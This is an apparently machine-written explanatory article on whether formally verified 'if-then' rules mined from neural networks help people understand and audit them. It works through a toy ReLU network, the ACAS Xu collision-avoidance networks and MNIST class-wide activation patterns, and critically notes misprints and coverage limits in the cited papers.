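# Do formally mined properties of neural networks help people understand and audit them?

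## What a mined property is and what an auditor could use it for

Training a neural network adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down in advance what the network should do on every input, and reading the weights reveals very little about what it will do. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, can partly address this problem. A mined property is an "if this, then that" rule that a program extracts from a trained network and then proves true for every input the rule covers. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the form of such rules and tried them on an aircraft collision-avoidance network and on classifiers of handwritten digits. They hoped that the rules could explain a network's decisions and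 also supply the written specification that a trained network lacks. A proof shows that a rule is true, but not that it helps anyone understand or judge the network.

### Neurons, patterns and verifiers

Much of this work concerns networks built from ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when it is zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the one before, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer, or class. The network predicts the class with the best score.

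An activation pattern is a list of neurons with a requirement for each, on or off. Neurons missing from the list may do either. Gopinath and colleagues compare patterns to the paths through an ordinary program: two inputs that take the same branch at every "if" get the same treatment, and so do two inputs that switch the same neurons on and off. A mined property then has the form

for all x: σ(x) ⇒ P(F(x))

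where F is the network, x an input, σ the precondition (usually an activation pattern) and P the postcondition, for instance "class 1 has the highest score". The words "for all" carry the weight. A pattern usually covers infinitely many inputs, so no amount of testing can establish the rule.

A verifier is a program that checks such a rule by searching for an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. Showing that no such input exists proves the rule, while finding one gives a counterexample that disproves it. The search is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a single linear formula, which standard solvers handle easily. However, the number of on/off combinations doubles with every neuron. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers can solve the problem exactly for such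 networks, but in practice they often relax it and enclose the output within approximate bounds. This is faster but can leave a true rule undecided.

Developers of these tools compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Many verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a real computer rounds. Ladner and colleagues therefore put counterexamples that break a property only within a margin of 0.0001 in a separate class, and they concede that inputs extremely close to a boundary may still change sides with the numerical details. A sound rule, one that holds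 for every input meeting its precondition, is therefore sound for the exact network, but the running program can differ at the very edge of the rule's region.

### A rule small enough to check by hand

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the idea on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four hidden neurons. Call the neurons of the first hidden layer a and b, and those of the second c and d. With the weights filled in, the network computes:

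a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

It predicts class 1 when y₁ is greater than y₂. For example, on the input (1, −1), a is 2 and b is 0, so c is 1 and d is 0. The scores are then 1 and −1, so it predicts class 1.

The mined rule is "if a is on and b is off, the prediction is class 1". We can prove it by translating the pattern into conditions on the input. Neuron a is on exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0, and it then outputs x₁ − x₂. Neuron b is off exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and it then outputs 0. So c receives 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and switches on. Neuron d receives −0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is negative, and stays off. The scores are therefore 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and its negative, and y₁ is the larger. The proof uses only the two inequalities, so the rule holds at every point that satisfies them, including (1, −1) and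 (−3, −1000).

With x₁ plotted to the right and x₂ upwards, the two inequalities define a wedge that opens downwards from the origin and covers a quarter of the plane. The wedge is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Any point between two points p and q in the wedge is a mixture, t·p + (1 − t)·q, with t between 0 and 1. Its value of x₁ − x₂ is the same mixture of two positive numbers, so it is positive, and its value of x₁ + x₂ is the same mixture of two numbers that are zero or less, so it is zero or less.

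The same reasoning applies to deep networks, as long as the pattern also fixes all the neurons that feed into each neuron it includes. Gopinath and colleagues prove this layer by layer. Once the earlier neurons are fixed, each later one receives a linear function of the input, so requiring it to be on or off adds one more linear inequality. A rule of this kind is an input property, and it defines a single convex region, which is easy to draw when there are two inputs.

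A layer property constrains neurons in one inner layer and leaves earlier layers unconstrained. In the example, "c on and d off" also forces class 1, because then y₁ = c, which is positive, and y₂ = −c. This rule covers the whole wedge plus a region where a and b are both on and 3x₁ > 7x₂. It covers more of the plane, but describing the inputs it covers now means describing two regions instead of one. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the number of regions can be enormous. Much of the difficulty in making mined rules useful is that rules covering more inputs tend to be harder to picture.

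### Two ways to mine a rule

One method starts from a single input's activation pattern and removes conditions from it. For the input (1, −1), the example network's pattern is a on, b off, c on, d off, and this full pattern forces class 1. (When a full pattern does not force the output, the method adds the missing condition as a linear inequality.) The method then removes the conditions one layer at a time, starting from the last, and uses the verifier to check each time whether the rule still holds. It holds without the conditions on c and d. It fails when the method also removes those on a and b, since (0, 1) goes to class 2, so the method restores that layer and tries removing its conditions one neuron at a time. Without the condition on b, the input (4, 3) is a counterexample. Without the condition on a, the input (−1, 0) is a counterexample, because all four neurons are off and the scores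 tie at zero. Both conditions are therefore needed, which gives the rule proved above.

The remaining pattern is minimal, meaning that removing any neuron from it would break the rule. It need not be the smallest or the widest possible, because removing neurons in a different order can produce a different minimal pattern. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, apply the same loosening to a pattern that most inputs of a class share, which takes up to one verifier call per neuron. In a slice of an aircraft network's inputs, a class-wide pattern covered 26% of the region where the network gives one particular advisory, and dropping the unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%.

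The other method learns candidate rules from data and calls the verifier only at the end. It runs many inputs through the network, records which neurons of a chosen layer are on, and notes whether the postcondition held. Gopinath and colleagues give five such records for the example network (the y₁ column follows from the weights):

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron a | Neuron b | y₁ | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
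| (0, −1) | on | off | 0.5 | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 0.3 | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | −0.1 | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | −0.2 | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 | yes |

A standard algorithm then fits a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the neurons that sorts the records by outcome. Every path that ends in a group with a single outcome is a candidate rule. Here the path "a on, b off" ends in two records, both class 1. The path "a on, b on" ends in a mixed group, so the method discards it.

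The final proof is needed because a rule can fit every record and still be false. The shorter rule "if b is off, class 1" also fits all five records, since neuron b is off in only two of them and class 1 wins both times. But the rule fails at (−1, 0), where there is a tie, and the verifier would return a counterexample like this one. When that happens, Gopinath and colleagues tighten the pattern by constraining more neurons of the layer and try again.

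Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned this second method into a tool that calls the verifier Marabou. Its rules can use thresholds on a neuron's value as well as whether the neuron is on or off. The tool first attempts a proof on a box drawn around all the recorded inputs that follow the rule. If that fails, it narrows the region, as a last resort to a single recorded input, where the proof always succeeds because only one case is left to check. A proved rule may therefore be very informative or hardly informative at all, depending on how far the tool had to shrink the region.

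### Support, coverage and vacuity

Support is the number of inputs in a dataset that meet the precondition. In the table above, "a on, b off" has a support of 2 out of 5, and the layer property "c on, d off" has a support of 3.

Coverage is the share of realistic inputs that meet the precondition, so it depends on which inputs the network will receive in use. If inputs to the example network come equally often from all directions around the origin, the wedge covers 25% of them and the layer property about 44%. If the two input values are instead speeds, which are never negative, every input except the origin switches b on. At the origin, both a and b are off, so the wedge's coverage drops to zero, although the proof is unchanged. A dataset's support is a decent estimate of coverage only if the dataset resembles the inputs the network will receive, and an auditor has to establish that by other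 means.

A vacuous property is worse still, because no input meets its precondition. For example, the pattern "c on and d on" requires a to be greater than 0.4b for c to be on and less than 0.2b for d to be on, which is impossible because b is never negative. The verifier will find no counterexample to "if c and d are both on, the prediction is class 1", so it will prove that rule, and it will prove the same rule with class 2 for the same reason.

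Engineers who verify hardware know that a specification can pass vacuously. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of the requirement that an acknowledgment must follow every request, which a system satisfies if it never receives a request. They cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Both mining methods have some protection against this because they start from recorded inputs, and at least one input meets each pattern. A more likely problem with mined rules is a precondition that only a few inputs meet. Bounds can also be vacuous, such as a proof that a classifier is right at least 0% of the time, which is true of every classifier.

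### True of the network, and right

A proof of a mined rule shows that the network behaves in a certain way, but not whether it should. If the designer of the example network had wanted class 2 throughout the wedge, the rule would still be true, but it would describe a fault.

Gopinath and colleagues deliberately mined a rule about a digit classifier's mistake. They took an image of a 1 that the network misread as a 2, extracted the pattern behind the mistake, and computed a box of other images around it that the network misreads in the same way. Such a rule may be more useful for debugging the network than a rule about its successes. But a reader who takes "formally proved" to mean "correct" will wrongly conclude that the network reads those images correctly.

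The distinction blurs when researchers propose mined patterns as specifications, that is, as statements of what the network ought to do. As Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, defining the digit 1 exactly in terms of pixels is no easier than programming a digit recogniser by hand, which is the task people gave to machine learning. They suggest that a proved pattern could serve as a candidate definition. Yet a pattern mined from the network inherits the network's errors. Their own proved pattern for the digit 1 also covers a test image whose official label is 7. They blame noisy data, and some of the images in question do look ambiguous to people. The proof does not show whether the network or the label is right, so a mined rule becomes a specification only when someone who knows the task reads it and agrees with it.

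### What an auditor could want

An auditor is a person or team who did not build the model and must judge whether it behaves acceptably. For the most capable AI systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as work in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously check what developers claim about safety and security, and assess whether their systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Mining needs that kind of access because it examines a network's inner neurons and uses the weights in its proofs. Each proof applies to one fixed set of weights, so further training voids it. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that audit findings in general should state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

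At the most basic level, an auditor might want to predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Using the wedge rule, a person can tell without running the model that (−2, −5) goes to class 1, because the difference is 3 and the sum is −7, so both inequalities hold. Researchers call this test of understanding "simulation".

Auditors can also use failed proofs to look for faults, because each counterexample is an input that follows the usual pattern but gets an unusual answer. The 2025 tool can mine rules for the postcondition "the network is wrong", and these rules can flag doubtful outputs while the system is running.

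An auditor can also use mined properties to check a claim. Suppose the developer of the example network says that it answers class 1 whenever x₂ is negative. The verifier refutes this with an input such as (−2, −1), where the scores tie, and the mined wedge then shows part of the claim that does hold. When a claim is true but too hard to prove in one step, a mined layer pattern can split the proof into two steps. The first proves that all the claim's inputs meet the pattern, and the second proves that the pattern forces the claimed output.

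Four conditions must hold for a true rule to be useful in these ways. Its coverage must be high enough that it applies to inputs that occur in practice. A person must be able to read it, which is easy with two inequalities in two inputs but much harder with an image of 784 pixels, where every inequality may involve all 784. Reading it must also help that person predict better or catch more faults. Even a readable rule may not do this, and only experiments with people can show whether it does. Finally, the method must scale to the models that auditors most worry about. The verifier is the obvious bottleneck. When Geng, Wang and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, they had to leave the patterns unproved because the verification tools of 2024 could not handle a network of that size.

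## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: rules that experts confirmed

Mined rules are most likely to help people understand and audit a network when it is small enough for a verifier to handle and its inputs already mean something to people. ACAS Xu meets both conditions. It is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bak and Tran (2022) describe the design in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The system tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Engineers first computed the advisories offline and stored them in a large table, which they later compressed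 by a factor of 1,000 into neural networks.

Five of the system's seven inputs describe the encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle from the own aircraft's nose to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's (ψ), and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, only determine which of 45 networks is used, so each network takes just the first five as inputs.

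Gopinath and colleagues analysed the network labelled 1_1, which, according to Bak and Tran, handles aircraft at the same altitude when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. They had 384,221 inputs with known advisories to mine from.

### From neuron patterns to ranges of distance and speed

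Mining took about 45 seconds per layer. Gopinath and colleagues chose to prove a layer 5 pattern that leads to the output "clear of conflict". The pattern has a support of 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the dataset. The verifier Reluplex could not prove it as mined, so they tightened it in two refinement steps. Reluplex then proved it in less than five minutes. The proved version fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

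They don't report the support of this tightened version. Their first refinement step adds only neurons on which all the supporting inputs agree, so it leaves the support unchanged. Their second step copies the state of the whole layer from a single input and could cut the support sharply. The tightened version fixes 48 neurons, which suggests they used only the first step, since the second would fix all 50. But the 28% support is certain only for the unproved pattern.

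A pilot could not interpret a list of 48 neurons, so Gopinath and colleagues broke the layer property into input properties by also fixing the neurons in the earlier layers. From 5,532 of the supporting inputs, or 1.4% of the dataset, they obtained 3,600 such properties. They proved all of them at about a minute each, which took about 60 hours in total. Each property groups one and a half recorded inputs on average.

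Each input property is a convex region defined by more than 200 linear inequalities, so Gopinath and colleagues fitted a box inside each region, which gives every input a lowest and a highest value. The box lies inside the region if each inequality holds at the corner where it is closest to failing. That condition is linear, so a standard solver can search for the box with the largest total width. Gopinath and colleagues also limited each range to the values that occur among the recorded inputs that follow the pattern.

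The wedge from the small example network shows how much this limit matters. The wedge fills a quarter of the plane, but only two of the five recorded inputs fall in it, (0, −1) and (1, −1). Because both have x₂ = −1, the limit reduces the widest box to a line segment with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ = −1.

The result for ACAS Xu is at least easy to read. One rule gives "clear of conflict" when the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet, θ is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, ψ is −2.83, the own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is 300. This means the intruder is six or seven miles away, to the left and more or less behind, flying in nearly the opposite direction. A drawing of the situation makes it clear why no turn is needed.

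The researchers obtained another rule by starting from one recorded input and dropping its values one at a time, while the verifier checked that the remaining values still forced a mined pattern in layer 2. Both speeds were irrelevant when the distance is 48,608 feet, θ is −3.14 and ψ is −2.83. This also makes sense, because the intruder is straight behind and flying away, so the distance grows whatever the speeds are.

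### What the experts' agreement is worth

Gopinath and colleagues report that domain experts validated the box rules and confirmed the rule about speeds as "valid and novel". This is evidence that people who know the subject could read mined rules and found them sensible, which is more than most work on mined properties offers.

The evidence from the experts is also very limited. Gopinath and colleagues do not report how many experts they asked, what the experts saw, how many rules they rejected, or what they already knew about the network. An expert can approve the rule about speeds from geometry alone, without learning anything about how the network behaves elsewhere. In a stronger test, experts would predict the network's advisory in new encounters, with and without the rules, or review the rules with some false ones mixed in, to see whether they rejected those.

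Some of the validated rules may not have been proved. The boxes came both from the 3,600 proved properties, which all conclude "clear of conflict", and from high-support patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours. One of the two example boxes that Gopinath and colleagues print leads to "strong left". By their own account, that box must come from the unproved group, so it seems to be a plausible rule that experts liked and not a mined property in the strict sense.

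Even a long list of sensible rules would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because each rule concerns one advisory at one moment, while an encounter is a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran examined whole encounters by working backwards from every near mid-air collision, which they define as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. They computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and which advisory would have led there, then repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

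To make this feasible, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and refined the grid whenever a proof failed. They eventually found collisions that also occur without rounding. The networks failed under easy conditions, since the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These were early prototype networks, and Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe under tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft being advised. Still, the system as a whole could steer an aircraft into a collision, although experts approved rules about one of its networks.

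### How much of the airspace the rules cover

Gopinath and colleagues list 20 of the 3,600 boxes in an appendix. In 16 of them ψ has a single value, −3.14, and in the other four it varies by only 0.01 radians. All 20 therefore describe an intruder flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Two of the four boxes where ψ varies fix the intruder's speed at zero, so every input can vary in only two of the 20 boxes.

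The larger of these two boxes allows distances from 13,670 to 25,541 feet, θ from 1.87 to 2.19, ψ from −3.14 to −3.13, own speeds from 571 to 811 feet per second, and intruder speeds from 600 to 943 feet per second. It fills about one millionth of the network's input space, based on the operating ranges that Bak and Tran give for each input. Even 3,600 non-overlapping boxes of that size would fill less than 0.4% of it. Real encounters are not spread evenly over the input space, so these fractions don't measure the share of encounters that the boxes cover. But a box with an exact value for ψ covers practically no real encounters, however they are distributed, because a measured angle will almost never equal that value.

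The single values probably come from the data, not the network. The angles in the printed rules look like rounded tenths of π (2.5133 is 0.8π and −2.83 is close to −0.9π), which suggests that the recorded inputs lie on a grid, perhaps the grid of the original table. If so, all the inputs behind a box can easily share one angle, and the limit on ranges then reduces the box to that angle, as it did in the wedge. The region that the verifier proved may be considerably thicker. Boxes that could extend beyond the recorded inputs would cover more and still be sound.

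The layer patterns cover far more, but there are far too many of them to read. These are the numbers for layer 5:

| Advisory | Mined patterns | Support of all patterns together | Support of the largest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 834 | 2,237,734 (as printed) | 109,147 |
| Weak left | 776 | 3,742 | 120 |
| Weak right | 1,139 | 7,744 | 1,324 |
| Strong left | 1,745 | 20,059 | 2,097 |
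| Strong right | 1,590 | 23,580 | 2,133 |

The five layers listed contain about 45,000 patterns in total. The only pattern that covers many inputs is for "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing. An auditor would care more about when the network orders a turn, and in which direction, but the patterns for turns cover few inputs each. In layer 5, the 776 weak-left patterns cover an average of about five recorded inputs each. A person would learn little more from reading them all than from reading the 3,742 inputs themselves.

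### A rule that no encounter can satisfy

The table contains two errors. It lists a total support of 2,237,734 for the clear-of-conflict patterns, which is larger than the dataset. The total cannot exceed the dataset's size because each input follows only one path through a decision tree, so the number probably has an extra digit. The table also lists the largest pattern's support as 109,147, while the text lists it as 109,417.

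The strong-left box contains a more serious error. As printed, it requires a distance of 499 feet, −0.314 ≤ θ ≤ −3.14, −3.14 ≤ ψ ≤ 0, an own speed between 100 and 571 feet per second, and an intruder speed between 0 and 150. No θ can be both at least −0.314 and at most −3.14, so no encounter meets the precondition. The rule is therefore vacuous, and a verifier would prove it no matter which advisory it named.

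This is probably a misprint, with the two limits on θ swapped. With the limits corrected, the intruder is somewhere on the right, and a strong left turn away from it is reasonable. Even the corrected rule is odd, though, because this network handles aircraft at the same altitude, and at 499 feet apart they already meet Bak and Tran's definition of a near mid-air collision. An auditor therefore learns from the rule what the network does after the system has failed.

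Gopinath and colleagues had already corrected the paper once, to fix the definitions of the three ACAS Xu properties they checked, according to a note under the abstract. The θ limits are still wrong in the corrected version. These errors need not affect the proofs, because the verifier worked on the rules in the computer, not the ones in the paper. But an auditor reads the printed rule, which can contain copying errors even if the proof is sound. A simple safeguard is to have a program print the rules and to use the verifier to find one input that meets each precondition.

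Units create a similar risk because the networks take rescaled numbers while experts think in feet and radians, so someone has to translate each rule before the verifier can check it. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, treats this gap as a major obstacle to useful specifications, even for ACAS Xu. It proposes writing the rescaling into the specification so that the expert and the verifier use the same text.

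### Patterns as steps in a proof

The mined patterns were most clearly useful for splitting a proof in two at a layer pattern, which did not require anyone to read them. The first part proves that the inputs in question follow the pattern, and it needs only the layers up to that pattern. The second part proves that the pattern forces the output. It starts from a layer whose neurons are mostly fixed, so there are far fewer on/off combinations to search.

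Gopinath and colleagues used neuron patterns as intermediate steps in proving three properties that other researchers had previously checked directly with Reluplex. All three properties conclude clear of conflict, and the same layer-5 pattern was the best intermediate step for each. In the first, the intruder is between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away, to the left or behind, and flying in the opposite direction, with both aircraft moving fast. All 195 recorded inputs in this region that lead to clear of conflict follow the pattern. The proof from the region to the 48-neuron pattern took two minutes, and the proof from the pattern to the advisory took five. Reluplex needed 31 minutes to prove the property directly.

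That proof also shows that the 48-neuron version of the pattern covers at least the whole region, which is about 35 times as large as the larger of the two boxes described above. The layer property is therefore much more general than any box the experts could have read.

The other two properties were harder because the pattern covers only part of their regions. It covers 5,276 of 7,618 recorded inputs for the second and 256 of 441 for the third. Gopinath and colleagues used the pattern to divide the work into jobs that ran in parallel. They first checked each activation pattern that recorded inputs had produced, then the parts of the region outside the corresponding boxes.

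| Property | Reluplex directly | With the mined pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Second | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour, then jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Third | about 5 hours | 6 minutes, then jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

The gains in the last two rows are less clear because they compare one long run with many parallel ones, and the total computing time is missing. Still, a result within a few hours is much more useful than none after twelve. The pattern can also be reused, because once the verifier has proved that it leads to "clear of conflict", that half of the proof applies to any other region inside the pattern.

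This helps an auditor in a different way than the boxes do. A person supplies the claim, which is easy to understand, and the mined pattern only makes the proof computationally practical. It therefore doesn't matter that nobody can interpret 48 neurons, but a person has to think of the right claim, because this method cannot suggest one.

Better verifiers have since removed much of the need for mined patterns on networks this small. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues included 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Mined patterns could still help with larger networks, where direct proofs continue to time out.

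### What has followed since 2019

Gopinath and colleagues returned to ACAS Xu when they rebuilt their tool, Prophecy, in 2025. They split the same 384,221 inputs into 288,165 for mining and 96,056 for testing, and mined rules with thresholds on the neurons' values in an earlier layer. The example shows how to run the tool and how to ask Marabou for a proof of the clear-of-conflict rule, but it doesn't report the rule's support, the outcome of the proof or any new assessment by experts. The 2019 remarks are therefore the only expert validation of ACAS Xu rules in either paper.

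The 2025 paper also states that industry has explored Prophecy and its applications, and names NASA, Boeing, the US Department of Transportation and the FAA. Its three authors' affiliations include NASA Ames and the contractor KBR, so use at NASA is no surprise. But the paper claims only exploration, and does not describe a case in which one of these organisations changed a decision because of a mined rule. In most of the applications it lists, programs rather than people use the rules, to repair networks, flag doubtful outputs while a network is running, detect poisoned inputs and label test data. The latest experiment, on a vision-language model, involves a much larger network but no expert readers.

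Feature-guided analysis is one application that is meant for human readers. Its postcondition is something a person would recognise in an image, such as a runway's centre line, rather than the network's output. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate the method in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* and met obstacles that any outside auditor would recognise. The runway data belonged to Boeing and was unavailable, the original code was not public, and the retrained driving network had not been shared. They rebuilt the method by adapting Prophecy and tested it on handwritten digits and on microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system.

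On the lymphoma images, the rules were right 99.4% of the time on test data but caught only 46% of the images that had the feature. Both figures are measurements on samples, not proofs. The rules averaged 3.5 conditions for the runway network, 14 for lymphoma and 23 for digits. Formica and colleagues still judge the rules compact and "therefore likely to be interpretable by engineers". Their four research questions cover how accurate the rules are, how many cases they catch, and how both vary with the network, the data and the choice of features, but none involves showing a rule to an engineer.

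## Handwritten digits: from rules that hold for one image to rules for most of a class

Experts could read the aircraft rules because the network has five inputs, each with a name. An image classifier has hundreds of inputs, and none of them means much on its own. The standard test case is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a network receives 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 1. Since 2019 researchers have raised the coverage of mined MNIST rules from a handful of images to nearly a whole class, but the rules have not become readable.

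### Rules with a single image behind them

Gopinath and colleagues mined properties from a network with ten layers of ten ReLU neurons, small enough for Reluplex to handle. They loosened the activation patterns of single images as far as the verifier allowed and obtained 22 input properties. Although they had 60,000 training images, 11 of the properties have a support of 19 or fewer, meaning that at most 19 known images meet the precondition. Two have a support of 1.

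The support depends strongly on how far into the network the pattern reaches:

| Last layer in the pattern | Input properties | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 to 3,904 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 to 97 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 236 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 | 1 to 10 |

Each neuron that an input property fixes adds an inequality that an image must satisfy, so the longest pattern, which fixes all 100 neurons, imposes 100 inequalities. Differences in slant and thickness between two people's 1s can easily flip a neuron in an early layer, even if the later layers treat both images alike. But a property with fewer conditions can still have lower support. One property for the digit 1 fixes 20 neurons and has a support of 758, while another fixes only 16 and has a support of 2, perhaps because it came from an unusually written 1.

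To make the regions visible, Gopinath and colleagues fitted boxes inside them, as they did for the aircraft network. A pilot can picture the five ranges that make up an aircraft box, but a digit box has 784. A range such as "pixel 412 lies between 0.1 and 0.3" means nothing to a person, because the same pixel can be ink in one image of a 1 and background in another. So the researchers drew sample images from each box, for instance with every pixel at its lowest or highest value. They suggest that a developer could examine these images to see which characteristics led to the decision, but they don't report that any developer tried. Because each range stops at the recorded values, as in the aircraft boxes, a rule supported by only one image gets a box that contains only that image.

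Layer properties cover many more images. Six of the eight that Gopinath and colleagues list each cover between 3,075 and 5,333 training images. Each digit has about 6,000, so these rules cover roughly half to nine tenths of a class. Sample images covered by one of these rules show the same digit in different handwriting, which suggests that the later layers respond to something the variants share.

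The other two layer properties have supports of 19,962 for the digit 0 and 18,735 for the digit 1, and these numbers are hard to believe. The mining method discards patterns with mixed outcomes, so the network would have to classify at least 38,697 training images as 0 or 1, but only about 12,700 training images show those digits. Either the network misclassifies more than 40% of its training images or the two supports are wrong. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy.

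A large support also doesn't show that a rule is true. One layer property for the digit 6 fixes the ten neurons of the first layer and has a support of 3,904. One of the input properties for 6 fixes the same ten neurons plus one in the second layer, and it has the same support. The loosening method keeps a neuron only if the verifier finds a counterexample without it. If both rules require the same first-layer pattern, as the equal supports suggest, the layer property is false for some input, even though it holds for all 3,904 images.

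### Why neighbourhoods of training images cover no new images

Most verification research makes a simpler kind of claim. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes adversarial robustness as the most studied property, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses local robustness as its example of a common one. For one image and a radius ε, a local robustness rule states that the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. People can read this precondition easily because it describes slight changes to a picture they can see.

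A rule that holds around one image can miss other images that look the same to a person, because the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. For example, shifting a 1 sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along the edge of the stroke from black to white, which brings the distance close to 1, the maximum.

In 2022, Geng and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was clearly more than 0.05 apart, which was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. In one of their examples, the closest training image to a test image of a 1 is 0.5294 away, a difference of 135 out of 255 grey levels at some pixel. But an adversarial example, an altered image that the network misreads, in this case as an 8, lies only 0.2 from that training image. A rule wide enough to reach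 the test image would also cover the adversarial example, so it would be false and even a better verifier could not prove it.

In 2024, Geng and colleagues found that none of the 10,000 test images lies within 0.2 of a training image with the same label. An auditor who proved all of these neighbourhood rules would therefore have no guarantee about any of the test images.

### One pattern for a whole digit

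The 2022 work therefore describes a class by which neurons are on or off for most of its images, rather than by pixels. For each neuron, the method counts the share of a digit's training images that switch it on. If the share is at least δ, a number close to 1, the pattern requires the neuron to be on. If it is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be off. The pattern leaves out all other neurons. Building the pattern takes one pass through the data, and the verifier is used only afterwards, to check whether every input that follows the pattern gets the right digit.

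Geng and colleagues include a toy network with six neurons, in which ten training points belong to one class. Seven of these points produce the states on, on, off, off, on, off. Two differ only in that the first neuron is off, and one differs only in that the sixth neuron is on. Applying the method by hand gives the following patterns (the paper prints the one for δ = 1 with the states of neurons 4 and 5 swapped):

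| δ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | any | on | off | off | on | any | 10 |
| 0.9 | any | on | off | off | on | off | 9 |
| 0.8 | on | on | off | off | on | off | 7 |

Lowering δ adds conditions, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer points follow it. Coverage can be lower than δ, as the last row shows. At δ = 0.8, each neuron's condition holds for at least 80% of the points, but only 70% satisfy all the conditions, because different points fail different ones.

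The effect is much larger in a real network. The main MNIST network has four layers of 256 neurons, and at δ = 0.99 the pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 of the 1,024 neurons. These are the results for the 1,135 test images of a 1:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow | Share | Images of other digits that follow | Does the pattern force the answer 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 99% | 8 | no |
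| 0.99 | 959 | 84% | 0 | yes, proved |
| 0.95 | 456 | 40% | 0 | yes |
| 0.90 | 126 | 11% | 0 | yes |

The patterns in the last two rows need no separate proof because they include every condition of the proved pattern, plus others. At δ = 1.00 the pattern is too loose. Even when Marabou searched only within 0.2 of one image of a 1, it could rule out just two of the nine other digits. At δ = 0.99 the proof covers every input that follows the pattern, however far it is from any training image. For the first time, a single proved rule applied to most of the unseen images of a digit.

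The 84% is the result for the digit 1, which has the highest coverage of the ten digits. The figure is often quoted as a result for MNIST as a whole, including in the paper's own abstract. At δ = 0.99, 78% of the test images (7,815 of 10,000) follow the pattern for their own digit. The lowest share is 71%, for the digit 8.

The proof also covers only the digit 1. Geng and colleagues report no proof for the full region of any other digit's pattern, and one of their experiments shows that the rule for the digit 9 is false. The verifier searched within 0.3 of an image of a 9 and found an input that follows the 9 pattern but that the network classifies as a 4. About 82% of the test images of a 9 follow this pattern. A rule with a stricter pattern might be provable, but only 27% of those images would follow the pattern at δ = 0.95.

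They did prove one property for all ten digits at δ = 0.99, which is that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. It often holds simply because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. The property fails at δ = 1.00, where they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

### Photographs are harder

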